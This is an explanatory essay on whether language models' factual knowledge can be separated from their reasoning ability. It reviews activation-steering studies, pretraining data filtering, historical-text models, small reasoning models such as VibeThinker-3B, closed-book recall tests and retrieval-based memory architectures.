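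Researchers gave four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two groups of questions. One group mostly needed reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. The other mostly needed recall, such as questions from PopQA, a dataset about people and things in Wikidata. For each group, they averaged the model's vectors at the last token of the question. Subtracting the recall average from the reasoning average gives a direction that points from recall towards reasoning.

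In all four models, this direction separated the two groups, in English and Chinese and across subjects. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each question in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning. The ratings closely matched how far along the direction each question's vector lay. The rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, lay near the middle.

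Hong and colleagues then pushed the vectors towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions. Gemma 2 9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the MMLU-Pro questions rated as reasoning. Most of the other gains were modest. On GSM8K the four models improved by 0.8 to 4.1 points, and on a multilingual version of it Mistral didn't improve at all. They had tuned the strength of the push beforehand on other questions, and someone has to know whether a question calls for reasoning or recall before choosing which way to push.

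They also selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong and whose vectors lay on the side opposite to GPT-4o's rating. Pushing the vectors to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Because the model had got all of these questions wrong, its accuracy could not have fallen, and guessing again would have got some of them right.

One of these questions asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed v. The model first reasoned its way to v/4. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on frequency. Hong and colleagues class this as a recall question that the model overthought. But one could also say that the model reasoned badly for lack of a fact about sound, as Mowshowitz would predict.

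Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gives reasons to doubt that such a direction is a fixed part of how a model reasons. Nabi, an independent researcher, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 400 questions from four standard sets, matched for length. A single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost without error. But a simple program that saw only which words each question contained classified 96% of them correctly, so the direction might largely reflect the vocabulary of mathematics problems. Hong and colleagues' results across languages and subjects are evidence against this explanation for their larger models.

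Nabi then repeated the measurement on a version of the model that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics problems. A direction still separated the questions perfectly, but it differed from the original. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, averaged 0.45 across the layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. The model's vectors had shifted generally, so the change may not be specific to reasoning. Nabi studied one model and one training run, and didn't test whether changing the direction affects the answers.

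Even a stable direction would not show that facts could be removed, because a model can represent the difference between a history question and an algebra problem and still use many of the same weights for both. The direction that Hong and colleagues found can be used to push a model towards reasoning, but doing so doesn't free any of the space that the facts take up.

If knowledge and reasoning lie in different layers of the network, an engineer could shrink the layers that hold knowledge and leave the others alone. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (AAAI 2026), place knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. They had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions both immediately and after writing out their steps. They treat accuracy on the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy when the model writes out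 its steps as a measure of reasoning.

Yang and colleagues' evidence about layers comes from two of the models, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. They compared each layer's activity under the two prompts and found that it was similar in the lower layers but differed in the higher ones. They concluded that both ways of answering retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and that only the slower one adds reasoning in the higher layers. But higher layers help choose the next word, and a model about to write "A" has a different next word from one about to write "First". Activity in the higher layers would therefore differ whether or not they did any reasoning. Yang and colleagues didn't test their conclusion by switching off layers.

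Merullo and colleagues did intervene, and their results don't fit this division. When they edited layers 23 to 25 of 32, in the upper part of the network, the model lost factual recall but kept most of its logic. Geva and colleagues also describe recall as using both ends of the network, with early layers gathering associations and later ones picking out the answer.

The measure of knowledge is also doubtful, because it would count Llama 3's single-pass answer to "226 − 68" as knowledge, although the model probably works it out from narrow rules. Still, comparing quick answers with slow ones gave one result that bears on whether knowledge helps reasoning. When the models wrote out steps, the 1-billion-parameter Llama abandoned 52.6% of its correct quick answers, but the 70-billion-parameter version abandoned only 7.2%. The share of wrong quick answers they corrected differed much less, at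 29.4% for the smaller model and 38.1% for the larger. Guessing again among four options would correct 25%, so the smaller model gained very little from thinking longer.

Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorised more facts and therefore make fewer factual errors in their chains of thought. If so, memorised facts help a model reason by preventing errors in the intermediate steps. But a 70-billion-parameter model differs from a 1-billion-parameter one in much more than the facts it has memorised, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of those facts.

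### Leaving facts out from the start

Editing a trained model always leaves some doubt about whether a fact has been removed or is only hard to retrieve. Removing the relevant documents before training avoids this problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for safety reasons, to produce models that know little about the biology most relevant to making weapons.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models went through the remaining documents slightly more than once, so that they saw as much text as the unfiltered model.

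The filter worked. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, expect memorised text to come back after their edit.

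O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability when they tested the models on exam questions in 53 subjects outside biology, everyday physical common sense, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation of a description. Few of these questions need a long chain of reasoning, and the models were not especially strong for their size, so the tests could have missed a loss in harder reasoning.

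The filtered models could also use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. However, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they mostly test whether a model can find an answer in the text. A harder test would give the model several papers and ask for a conclusion that none of them states.

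These results show that a model can do without the facts of one specialised subject, at least on fairly simple tests. They give some support to the idea of a pure reasoner, but Mowshowitz could accept them too. More than 90% of the documents remained, with their facts about other subjects, and reasoning could require broad knowledge without requiring knowledge of every subject.

Models trained only on old text lack far more facts. Historians and social scientists want such models because their answers can't draw on knowledge of how events turned out. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, on books, parliamentary debates, court records and other English texts from 1700 to 1913. Its training data contains nothing about antibiotics, computers or either world war, apart from anything that slipped past the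 filters. To check this, they measured how well the model predicted the words in descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after the cutoff, while those of a modern Llama model stayed about as accurate.

Luo and colleagues compared several historical models with two modern ones on three multiple-choice tests. Two are the easier and harder sets of ARC, which consists of school science questions. In the third, HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing gives a score of about 25% on each test.

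| Model | Dates of training text | Parameters | ARC, easier | ARC, harder | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
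| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Qwen3-4B is well ahead of TypewriterLM with little more than half the parameters, but this lead can't be attributed to its knowledge of the modern world, because the training data also differed in size and quality. TypewriterLM was trained on only 54 billion tokens, repeated about two and a half times, and many of them contain errors from scanning old pages. Modern models are trained on far more text, and it is cleaner. The tests also use modern language and situations, so a historical model may fail a question because the setting is unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues point out that this makes weak reasoning hard to distinguish from unfamiliarity.

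Talkie-1930 better shows what a model can do without modern facts. It scored a little higher than GPT-2 XL on all three tests, even though it learned from text published before 1931. Some later information leaked in, since it could name the US president of 1936, but hardly enough to explain these scores. So a model can reach GPT-2 XL's modest level with almost no knowledge of the past ninety years. However, Talkie-1930 has about eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and it still holds many facts, mostly older ones.

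## What do small models that reason well fail to know?

Talkie-1930 and the edited version of OLMo lack many facts, but neither was a strong reasoner to begin with, so they can't show how well a model with few facts could reason. Several small models trained mainly for mathematics and code reason far better.

One of the strongest small reasoning models is VibeThinker-3B, which Sina Weibo released in June 2026. It has three billion parameters, three times Karpathy's guess for his cognitive core. Xu and colleagues report that it scored 94.3 out of 100 on AIME26, the 2026 edition of an American mathematics competition, about the same as models with hundreds of times as many parameters. It did much worse than those models on difficult science questions. Xu and colleagues take these results as a sign that a small model can hold the ability to reason but not broad knowledge.

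### How VibeThinker-3B learned to reason

Sina Weibo built VibeThinker on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba had already pretrained on trillions of tokens of code and other text. VibeThinker is small and learned to reason well, but it started with whatever facts its base model had learned, and nobody tried to remove them. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could store about 6 billion bits of knowledge.

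The first stage of further training was distillation. Xu and colleagues collected problems with reliable answers, or tests a program could run, and rewrote them into many new ones. Stronger models, which they don't name, attempted each problem several times. For new problems, Xu and colleagues treated the answer that most attempts reached as correct. They kept several different solutions to the same problem and discarded those with wrong answers or clearly faulty steps.

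The small model trained first on all of this material, which also included science and general conversation. It then trained on a harder selection, limited to solutions of at least 5,000 tokens for problems that the earlier VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

Next came reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Xu and colleagues gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. If it solves a share p of its attempts, the problem's weight is

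w = exp(−γD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

and γ sets how quickly the weight falls as p moves away from a half. With γ = 1, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it solves nine times out of ten has a weight of 0.69. A problem it always solves has little left to teach, and one it never solves gives no successful attempt to learn from.

The training covered mathematics, then code, then science. Xu and colleagues then gathered correct solutions from all three stages, trained a single model on them, and finally rewarded it for following instructions.

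Most of this training teaches methods better than facts. A model that lacks a fact can reach the right answer only by luck or by working it out. Before each stage of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues dropped the problems that the model never solved. Distillation could have passed on some facts, since the stronger models' solutions contain them.

The use of stronger models also fits Karpathy's view that models have to get larger before they can get smaller. VibeThinker-3B doesn't show that such a reasoner can be built without first training a large, knowledgeable model. It is also unclear how much of its ability came from its teachers. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Xu and colleagues did not run controlled comparisons for every stage, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed to the gain.

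### Level on mathematics, behind on science

The table gives scores out of 100. AIME26 and IMO-AnswerBench test competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench v6 and OJBench test programming. GPQA-Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
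| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 90.2 | 61.9 | 61.0 | – | 71.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker's 2.6-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on AIME26 amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 problems. Solving nearly all of them is still remarkable for a three-billion-parameter model.

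Leaked answers probably don't explain this. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on 32 programming problems from LeetCode contests held in April and May 2026. The model's training had ended by then, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. The model made four attempts at each problem, and 123 of its 128 programs passed every test, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

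VibeThinker got about 59 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions wrong, compared with 39 for gpt-oss-120b, 25 for Kimi K2.5 and 16 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Xu and colleagues' explanation, which they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, is that training can compress verifiable reasoning into a compact core, while broader knowledge always takes more parameters. They expect large models to remain the natural place for broad knowledge and small ones to specialise in reasoning.

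The hypothesis is plausible, but their own table supports it less clearly than they suggest. They write that the gap to the strongest models is more visible on GPQA-Diamond than on mathematics or code. On OJBench, however, a programming test marked by computer, VibeThinker trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points and Kimi K2.5 by 16, almost the same as its deficits of 22 and 17 on GPQA-Diamond. If the hypothesis is right, a compact core should keep up on this kind of test. Some of the apparent equality on AIME26 may arise because the test has become too easy to separate good models.

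The smaller VibeThinker-1.5B had shown a similar contrast seven months earlier. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that it cost about $7,800 to train from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, another Alibaba model. It scored 74.4 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.3 for the base model and 70.0 for the first version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. But on GPQA-Diamond it scored 46.7, compared with 71.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Mowshowitz predicted that a billion parameters would not be enough for a cognitive core. One and a half billion were enough to match DeepSeek-R1, a leading model in January 2025, at competition mathematics, though he had a much broader kind of thinking in mind.

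VibeThinker-1.5B was also weaker at code than at mathematics. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its base model, which was pretrained mostly on mathematical text and on little code. If they are right, further training could not fully make up for the gap, even in a subject where a program can check every answer. The model probably lacked knowledge of programming, much of it procedural.

### Is the science gap a gap in knowledge?

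GPQA-Diamond is a poor test of how many facts a model holds. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B on it by 6 points, though it has only a third more parameters and trails by almost 28 points on IMO-AnswerBench. It also does slightly better than GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and scores 75.0. If the test mainly measured how many facts a model could store, a model with 4 billion parameters could hardly match one 26 times its size.

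Training seems to explain much of the difference between the two small models. Qwen3.5-4B is a newer, general-purpose model, whereas VibeThinker started from an older one made for programming. A three-billion-parameter model trained on different data might answer more science questions without any more capacity to store facts.

The questions also mix knowledge with reasoning. For example, a question might describe a series of chemical reactions and ask which of four compounds is the final product. A model has to know what each reagent does and keep track of the molecule through every step, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether its knowledge or its reasoning failed.

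David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA in 2023 so that looking things up would not be enough to answer its questions. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, despite spending over half an hour on each question with free use of the web. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. These people probably lacked an understanding of the subject rather than a few facts. If VibeThinker has the same problem, a search tool might not close its gap. That would be a more serious limitation for a pure reasoner than not knowing long-tail facts, which it could look up.

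VibeThinker-1.5B scores 46.7 on GPQA-Diamond, up from 16.4 for its base model. Part of this improvement most likely came from learning how to answer the questions, although Xu and colleagues describe it as a substantial improvement in professional knowledge. The base model scored well below what random guessing would give, so it most likely often failed to give a usable answer at all.

There is some better evidence that VibeThinker-3B is short of knowledge. Xu and colleagues also ran it with a method that uses much more computation on each problem. The model writes 32 solutions, picks out five important claims from each, and tries to verify or refute each one. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim in five cuts the weight to about a third. The final answer is the one whose solutions have the largest total weight.

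This method cut errors on AIME26 by about half, from 5.7% to 2.9%, but on GPQA-Diamond by only about a tenth, from 29.8% to 27.1%. The smaller gain would make sense if many of the science questions depend on facts the model doesn't know, since checking its own claims can't supply them. But errors on IMO-AnswerBench also fell by only about a fifth. More checking helps little when the model rarely finds the right solution, whether because it lacks a fact or a method.

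Small differences between the models in the table are also somewhat unreliable. Raschka notes that the developers measured VibeThinker's scores themselves and took most of the others from published reports and leaderboards, so the models were not all tested the same way. The label "LiveCodeBench v6" can refer to a set of 131 problems or one of 454, and Xu and colleagues warn that the larger set generally gives higher scores. Their 2025 report lists 67.1 on GPQA-Diamond for Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning, but their 2026 report lists 81.9 for the closely related Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. A gap that wide between such similar models looks more like a difference in testing, or a mistake, than a difference in ability.

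### What closed-book tests show

A direct test would be to ask a small reasoning model simple factual questions and have it answer from its weights alone. Xu and colleagues report no such test for VibeThinker-3B. Ma and Hewitt ran one on four other models in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), and also gave those models competition mathematics problems. Neither author works for the models' developers, and they asked all four models the same questions.

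The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when it reasoned first. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google.

| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 12.7 | 7.4 | 64.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 55.1 | 28.0 | 85.8 |
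| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 60.1 | 30.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Undisclosed | 90.8 | 57.0 | 90.4 |

The smallest model solved nearly two-thirds of the mathematics problems but answered about one quiz question in eight. GPT-5.2 solved 1.4 times as many problems and answered seven times as many quiz questions. These scores are much stronger evidence than the GPQA-Diamond scores that a model can reason fairly well while knowing very little.

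The smallest model is also the best available guide to what VibeThinker-1.5B knows, because DeepSeek built it from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. VibeThinker-1.5B is far better at mathematics, but its training would have taught it little about pop singers or rivers, so it is unlikely to score far higher on TriviaQA. VibeThinker-3B has twice the parameters and a different base, and could know considerably more.

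The low score could come from the model's small size, which limits how many facts it can store, or from its training data, and this comparison can't separate the two. The base model was trained mostly on mathematics, so its training data would have contained fewer facts about the world than that of a general model with the same number of parameters.

Ma and Hewitt also made the models answer without reasoning first. The score for gpt-oss-20b fell from 80.9% to 25.9% on MATH, but only from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, so the model could answer most of the factual questions it got right without reasoning. Reasoning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score only from 11.8% to 12.7%. Thinking about related things can help a model retrieve a stored fact, as Calderon and colleagues also found, but this is little help to a model that has stored few facts.

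For the same reason, training a model to recall facts should help more with common facts than with rare ones. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Its score on new questions from that set rose to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, whose questions are much more obscure, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. Some of what looks like ignorance in small models is therefore poor access to facts they have stored, but they may have stored few obscure facts.

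### Confident answers to questions about obscure facts

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 for anyone to download, are good at mathematics and poor at recalling obscure facts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of about four thousand questions that were hard for GPT-4, and on PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people. The models had no access to the web. The mathematics scores below come from Xu and colleagues' comparison. HMMT25 is a harder student competition than AIME.

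| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME26, correct | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| HMMT25, correct | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| PersonQA, correct | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 53.2% | 49.1% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave no answer. The smaller one declined about 2% of the SimpleQA questions, though it answered fewer than 7% correctly, but it declined about 31% of the PersonQA questions. The rates may differ because questions that name an unfamiliar person are more likely than other obscure questions to trigger the kind of refusal that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

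This matters for Karpathy's proposal because his core has to detect when it lacks a fact and then search for it. A model that solves nine out of ten AIME problems can still be very bad at detecting this. OpenAI notes that browsing tends to reduce such errors, but the model must first choose to browse.

Models with similar reasoning ability can also differ in how well they recall facts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* puts gpt-oss-120b ahead of o4-mini, a model that OpenAI didn't release for download, on competition mathematics, though the two are close enough that the order depends on the test. On SimpleQA, however, o4-mini scored 23.4% and gpt-oss-120b scored 16.8%. OpenAI attributes the difference to smaller models having less world knowledge.

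### Does knowledge grow faster with size than reasoning does?

If Xu and colleagues are right, making a model bigger should add more to its knowledge than to its reasoning. Whether the two gpt-oss models fit this prediction depends on how their scores are compared. The larger model answers 2.5 times as many SimpleQA questions as the smaller one and does only slightly better on AIME26, but the smaller one already scores 90.2% on AIME26, which leaves little room for improvement. The larger model makes fewer than half as many errors on HMMT25, while on SimpleQA it fails only about a tenth less often.

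Odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, put improvements on high and low scores on the same scale. The larger model's odds are 2.8 times the smaller model's on SimpleQA and 2.7 times on HMMT25, which is nearly the same, but only 1.5 times on AIME26. So this pair of models doesn't show that facts benefit more from size than difficult reasoning does. The contrast in Ma and Hewitt's results is much larger, and it remains when measured in odds. Between their smallest model and GPT-5.2, the odds improve by a factor of about 5 on MATH and nearly 70 on TriviaQA, though these two models differ in far more than size.

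Researchers can separate size from training only by training the models themselves. Nicholas Roberts and colleagues did this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025). Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about as much computation as training one with two billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They trained models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets and looked for the size that did best on each skill.

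Larger models trained on less text did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better at writing code. The difference remained when Roberts and colleagues changed the mixture of training data, so the amount of code or general text didn't fully explain it. They also found that developers who chose a model's size using a test with the wrong balance of skills could misjudge the best number of parameters by nearly 50%.

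This supports the hypothesis better than VibeThinker's scores do, because the models differ in a controlled way. However, the study uses code generation as a proxy for reasoning in general, and writing code also requires remembering how programming languages and libraries work. It also concerns pretraining, whereas VibeThinker gained most of its skill afterwards. As the budget grew, the models that did best at code still improved with size, but they needed extra parameters less than extra text.

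The contrast is sharper when parameters are added to a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each feed-forward layer contains many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Adding experts gives the model more room to store information with hardly any more computation per token. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues increased the number of experts while keeping the number of weights used for each token fixed.

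Jelassi and colleagues found that as they added experts to their models, memorisation kept improving but reasoning levelled off. They tested this with artificial problems about graphs, which are networks of points and connections, and with tasks in which a model had to retrieve stored items. When they pretrained models on ordinary text and mathematics, extra experts again improved knowledge much more than reasoning. They also proved that some graph problems can't be solved with any number of experts of a certain width (the length of the vectors the model computes with), while an ordinary model that is only slightly wider can solve them. A model can store a fact in an expert it rarely uses, but working through a graph requires combining many pieces of information at once.

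This result supports the idea that the two abilities need different resources. It also weakens the case for removing facts to save computation. If long-tail facts can be stored in experts that are idle most of the time, they take up memory but add little computation per token. Goedecke's example of a model that multiplies through weights storing the kings of England to sort someone's email would then show a problem with how the model is organised more than with how many facts it stores. Removing facts would still save memory, which matters for a model that has to run on a phone.

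The two gpt-oss models, both mixtures of experts, don't fit this account neatly. The larger one has between five and six times as many parameters in total, but uses only about 1.4 times as many for each token. Going by Jelassi and colleagues' findings, most of its advantage should be in factual recall, but it also does much better on HMMT25 and LiveCodeBench. This may be because it has 50% more layers than the smaller model, and each layer adds a step of computation.

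Putting the facts in the prompt also helps small models more than larger ones, at least in relative terms. *NanoKnow* (2026) examines nanochat, a family of small language models that Karpathy designed and whose pretraining text is public. Larger versions answered more factual questions from memory. When the prompt included a passage from the training data containing the answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by an average factor of 2.4 for models with 20 layers and 1.9 for those with 34. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the factors were 4.4 and 2.6.

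Part of this difference is expected, because a model that already answers more questions correctly has less room to improve. Finding an answer in a short passage is also an easy form of reasoning. Still, the smaller models clearly lacked facts but could use them once provided, which is how a pure reasoner is supposed to work.

VibeThinker-3B has the small size and much of the reasoning skill that Karpathy wants, but it hasn't learned to search for what it doesn't know. According to Raschka, its developers state that they didn't train it to call tools. They recommend it for mathematics, code and science problems with checkable answers, and advise on Hugging Face's *VibeThinker 3B MLX* page that larger models may be better for questions about open-domain knowledge.

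## Can a model be trained with its facts stored outside its main weights?

VibeThinker-3B got its facts from a base model that had learned them in the usual way, mixed in with everything else in its training text. Several research groups have tried changing pretraining so that the model can look up facts or store them outside its main weights while it learns to predict text.

The idea depends on training adjusting the weights less when the model already gives the correct token a high probability. Training pushes up that token's raw score, from which the model computes its probability, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the next token is the length of the Golden Gate Bridge. A model that hasn't learned the length might give it a probability of 1%, so the push is 0.99, and repeated pushes of that size store the length in the weights. If a database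 has just inserted the length into the text, the model can copy it with a probability of 99%, and the push is only 0.01. Many passages strengthen copying because it also works for every other bridge, while the weights that might have stored this one length hardly change.

An early design called RETRO gave the model related passages from a huge text database during training. According to *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), this improved models with up to 7 billion parameters, and on some datasets the gain matched that from having ten times as many parameters. But with retrieval switched off, RETRO models still did about as well as ordinary ones, so the passages had not kept much knowledge out of the weights. This is probably because a related passage often lacks the exact fact the model has to predict next, so training still rewards the model for memorising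 it.

### A database that the model learns to query

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) gave the model the exact fact and also stopped training it to predict that fact. Later work calls the resulting model a limited-memory language model.

The researchers started with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample, and a smaller model trained on that sample marked the rest. Each marked fact became a database entry with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. They then inserted a database query and its value into the training text, just before the words that state the fact. For example, the model reads "Napoleon was born on", then a query for Napoleon's birth date, then the value, and then the date again as the sentence continues.

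The model trains on the ordinary words and on the query, but the training program doesn't score its predictions for the returned value. The model therefore learns when to write a query, what to put in it and how to copy the answer, but training does little to make it memorise the date. After training, it writes its own queries. A program finds the closest of the 54.6 million stored facts and inserts its value, or the word "unknown" if nothing is close enough.

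Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 to 382 million parameters, and compared each with a model of the same size and design trained on the same text without queries. Each model wrote short biographies, which were scored with FactScore, the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. The largest model scored 31.9, compared with 14.0 for its counterpart trained without queries. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0, though it was trained on much broader text.

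Five multiple-choice tests of common sense and easy science showed no loss of general ability. The largest model averaged 37.8%, compared with 37.7% for its ordinary counterpart. Random guessing would score 30.7%, so neither model showed much reasoning ability to begin with. Zhao and colleagues call these tests a sanity check and leave multi-step reasoning outside the scope of their study.

Their database can hold only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and an awkwardly worded query can miss the right entry. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a vector. (This is Yair Feldman of Cornell, not the Feldman who proved the bound on rare examples.) When the model produces a marker to show that a fact comes next, a program takes the model's internal vector at that point, finds the most similar stored vector, and inserts the words attached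 to it. During training, the model learns to match its internal vector to the vector of a question the fact would answer.

Their most extensively trained model had 360 million parameters and learned from 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. With a database of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, it scored 21.7% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Feldman and colleagues note that this beats Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a public leaderboard. But the test is meant to measure recall from a model's weights, so this compares a model that could look facts up with models that could not. The new models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding, which again involved little hard reasoning.

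### Switching the database off

If the facts are in the database, a model should do badly without it. The table gives percentage scores for models with the database on, the same models with it off, and ordinary models of the same size. The first three rows come from Zhao and colleagues' models and the rest from the 360-million-parameter model in *Co-LMLM*.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
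|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, biographies | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| 382 million, biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| 382 million, completing factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| 360 million, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| 360 million, PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| 360 million, SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| 360 million, completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| 360 million, biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

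In most rows, the model without its database does worse than an ordinary model, as expected if training has kept facts out of its weights. On TriviaQA, it answers only half as many questions. It does better than the ordinary model in two of the three rows for biographies. FactScore measures the share of a model's claims that are true, not how much it knows, so a model that has learned to leave names and dates to the database may score better by making vaguer claims.

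The weights also retain more facts than intended. Both larger models still complete at least a third of the factual statements. Some of these are easy to guess. For example, "actor" is a reasonable way to complete "Jaideep Sahni is an Indian ..." even for a model that has never encountered him. Other facts probably escaped the markup. Zhao and colleagues filtered out queries that the preceding text gave no reason to make, since a model reading from left to right could not learn to produce them. The facts behind those queries stay in the ordinary text, so the model trains on them as usual.

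A separate experiment is better evidence that specific facts can stay out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to look up facts about invented authors in a database, then deleted 5% of the database. A statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on the deleted facts, and its other abilities did not suffer. By contrast, when Merullo and colleagues removed memorised material from the weights of a finished model, they also damaged its arithmetic.

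One of the generated biographies shows that the weights still retain general knowledge, such as the fact that footballers join clubs in particular years. While writing about the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model queried the database for the year he joined a club, but the database returned the name of a club, Kawasaki Frontale. The model wrote "In 2013, he joined J1 League side Kawasaki Frontale", putting the club name where it belonged and making up the year.

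Deciding when to search is also hard for these models. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. On PopQA, most errors came from retrieving the wrong fact, and some came from not searching. The model rarely answered wrongly after retrieving the right fact, though these questions require little more than repeating it.

### Weights set aside for each subject

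In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) kept the facts in weights but separated those weights from the main ones. Their model uses a small core, called the anchor, for every text. It also has a large bank of extra weights, from which it uses only the few that suit the subject.

To organise the bank, they sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by subject, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more. A group at any level can have its own block of weights. When the model trains on a page about rare metals, for example, a program fetches the blocks for the broad and narrow groups the page belongs to and adds them to the anchor's feed-forward layers. Training then adjusts only these blocks and the anchor. With an anchor of 160 million parameters, the program fetches 18 million weights from a bank of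 4.6 billion, or one in 256.

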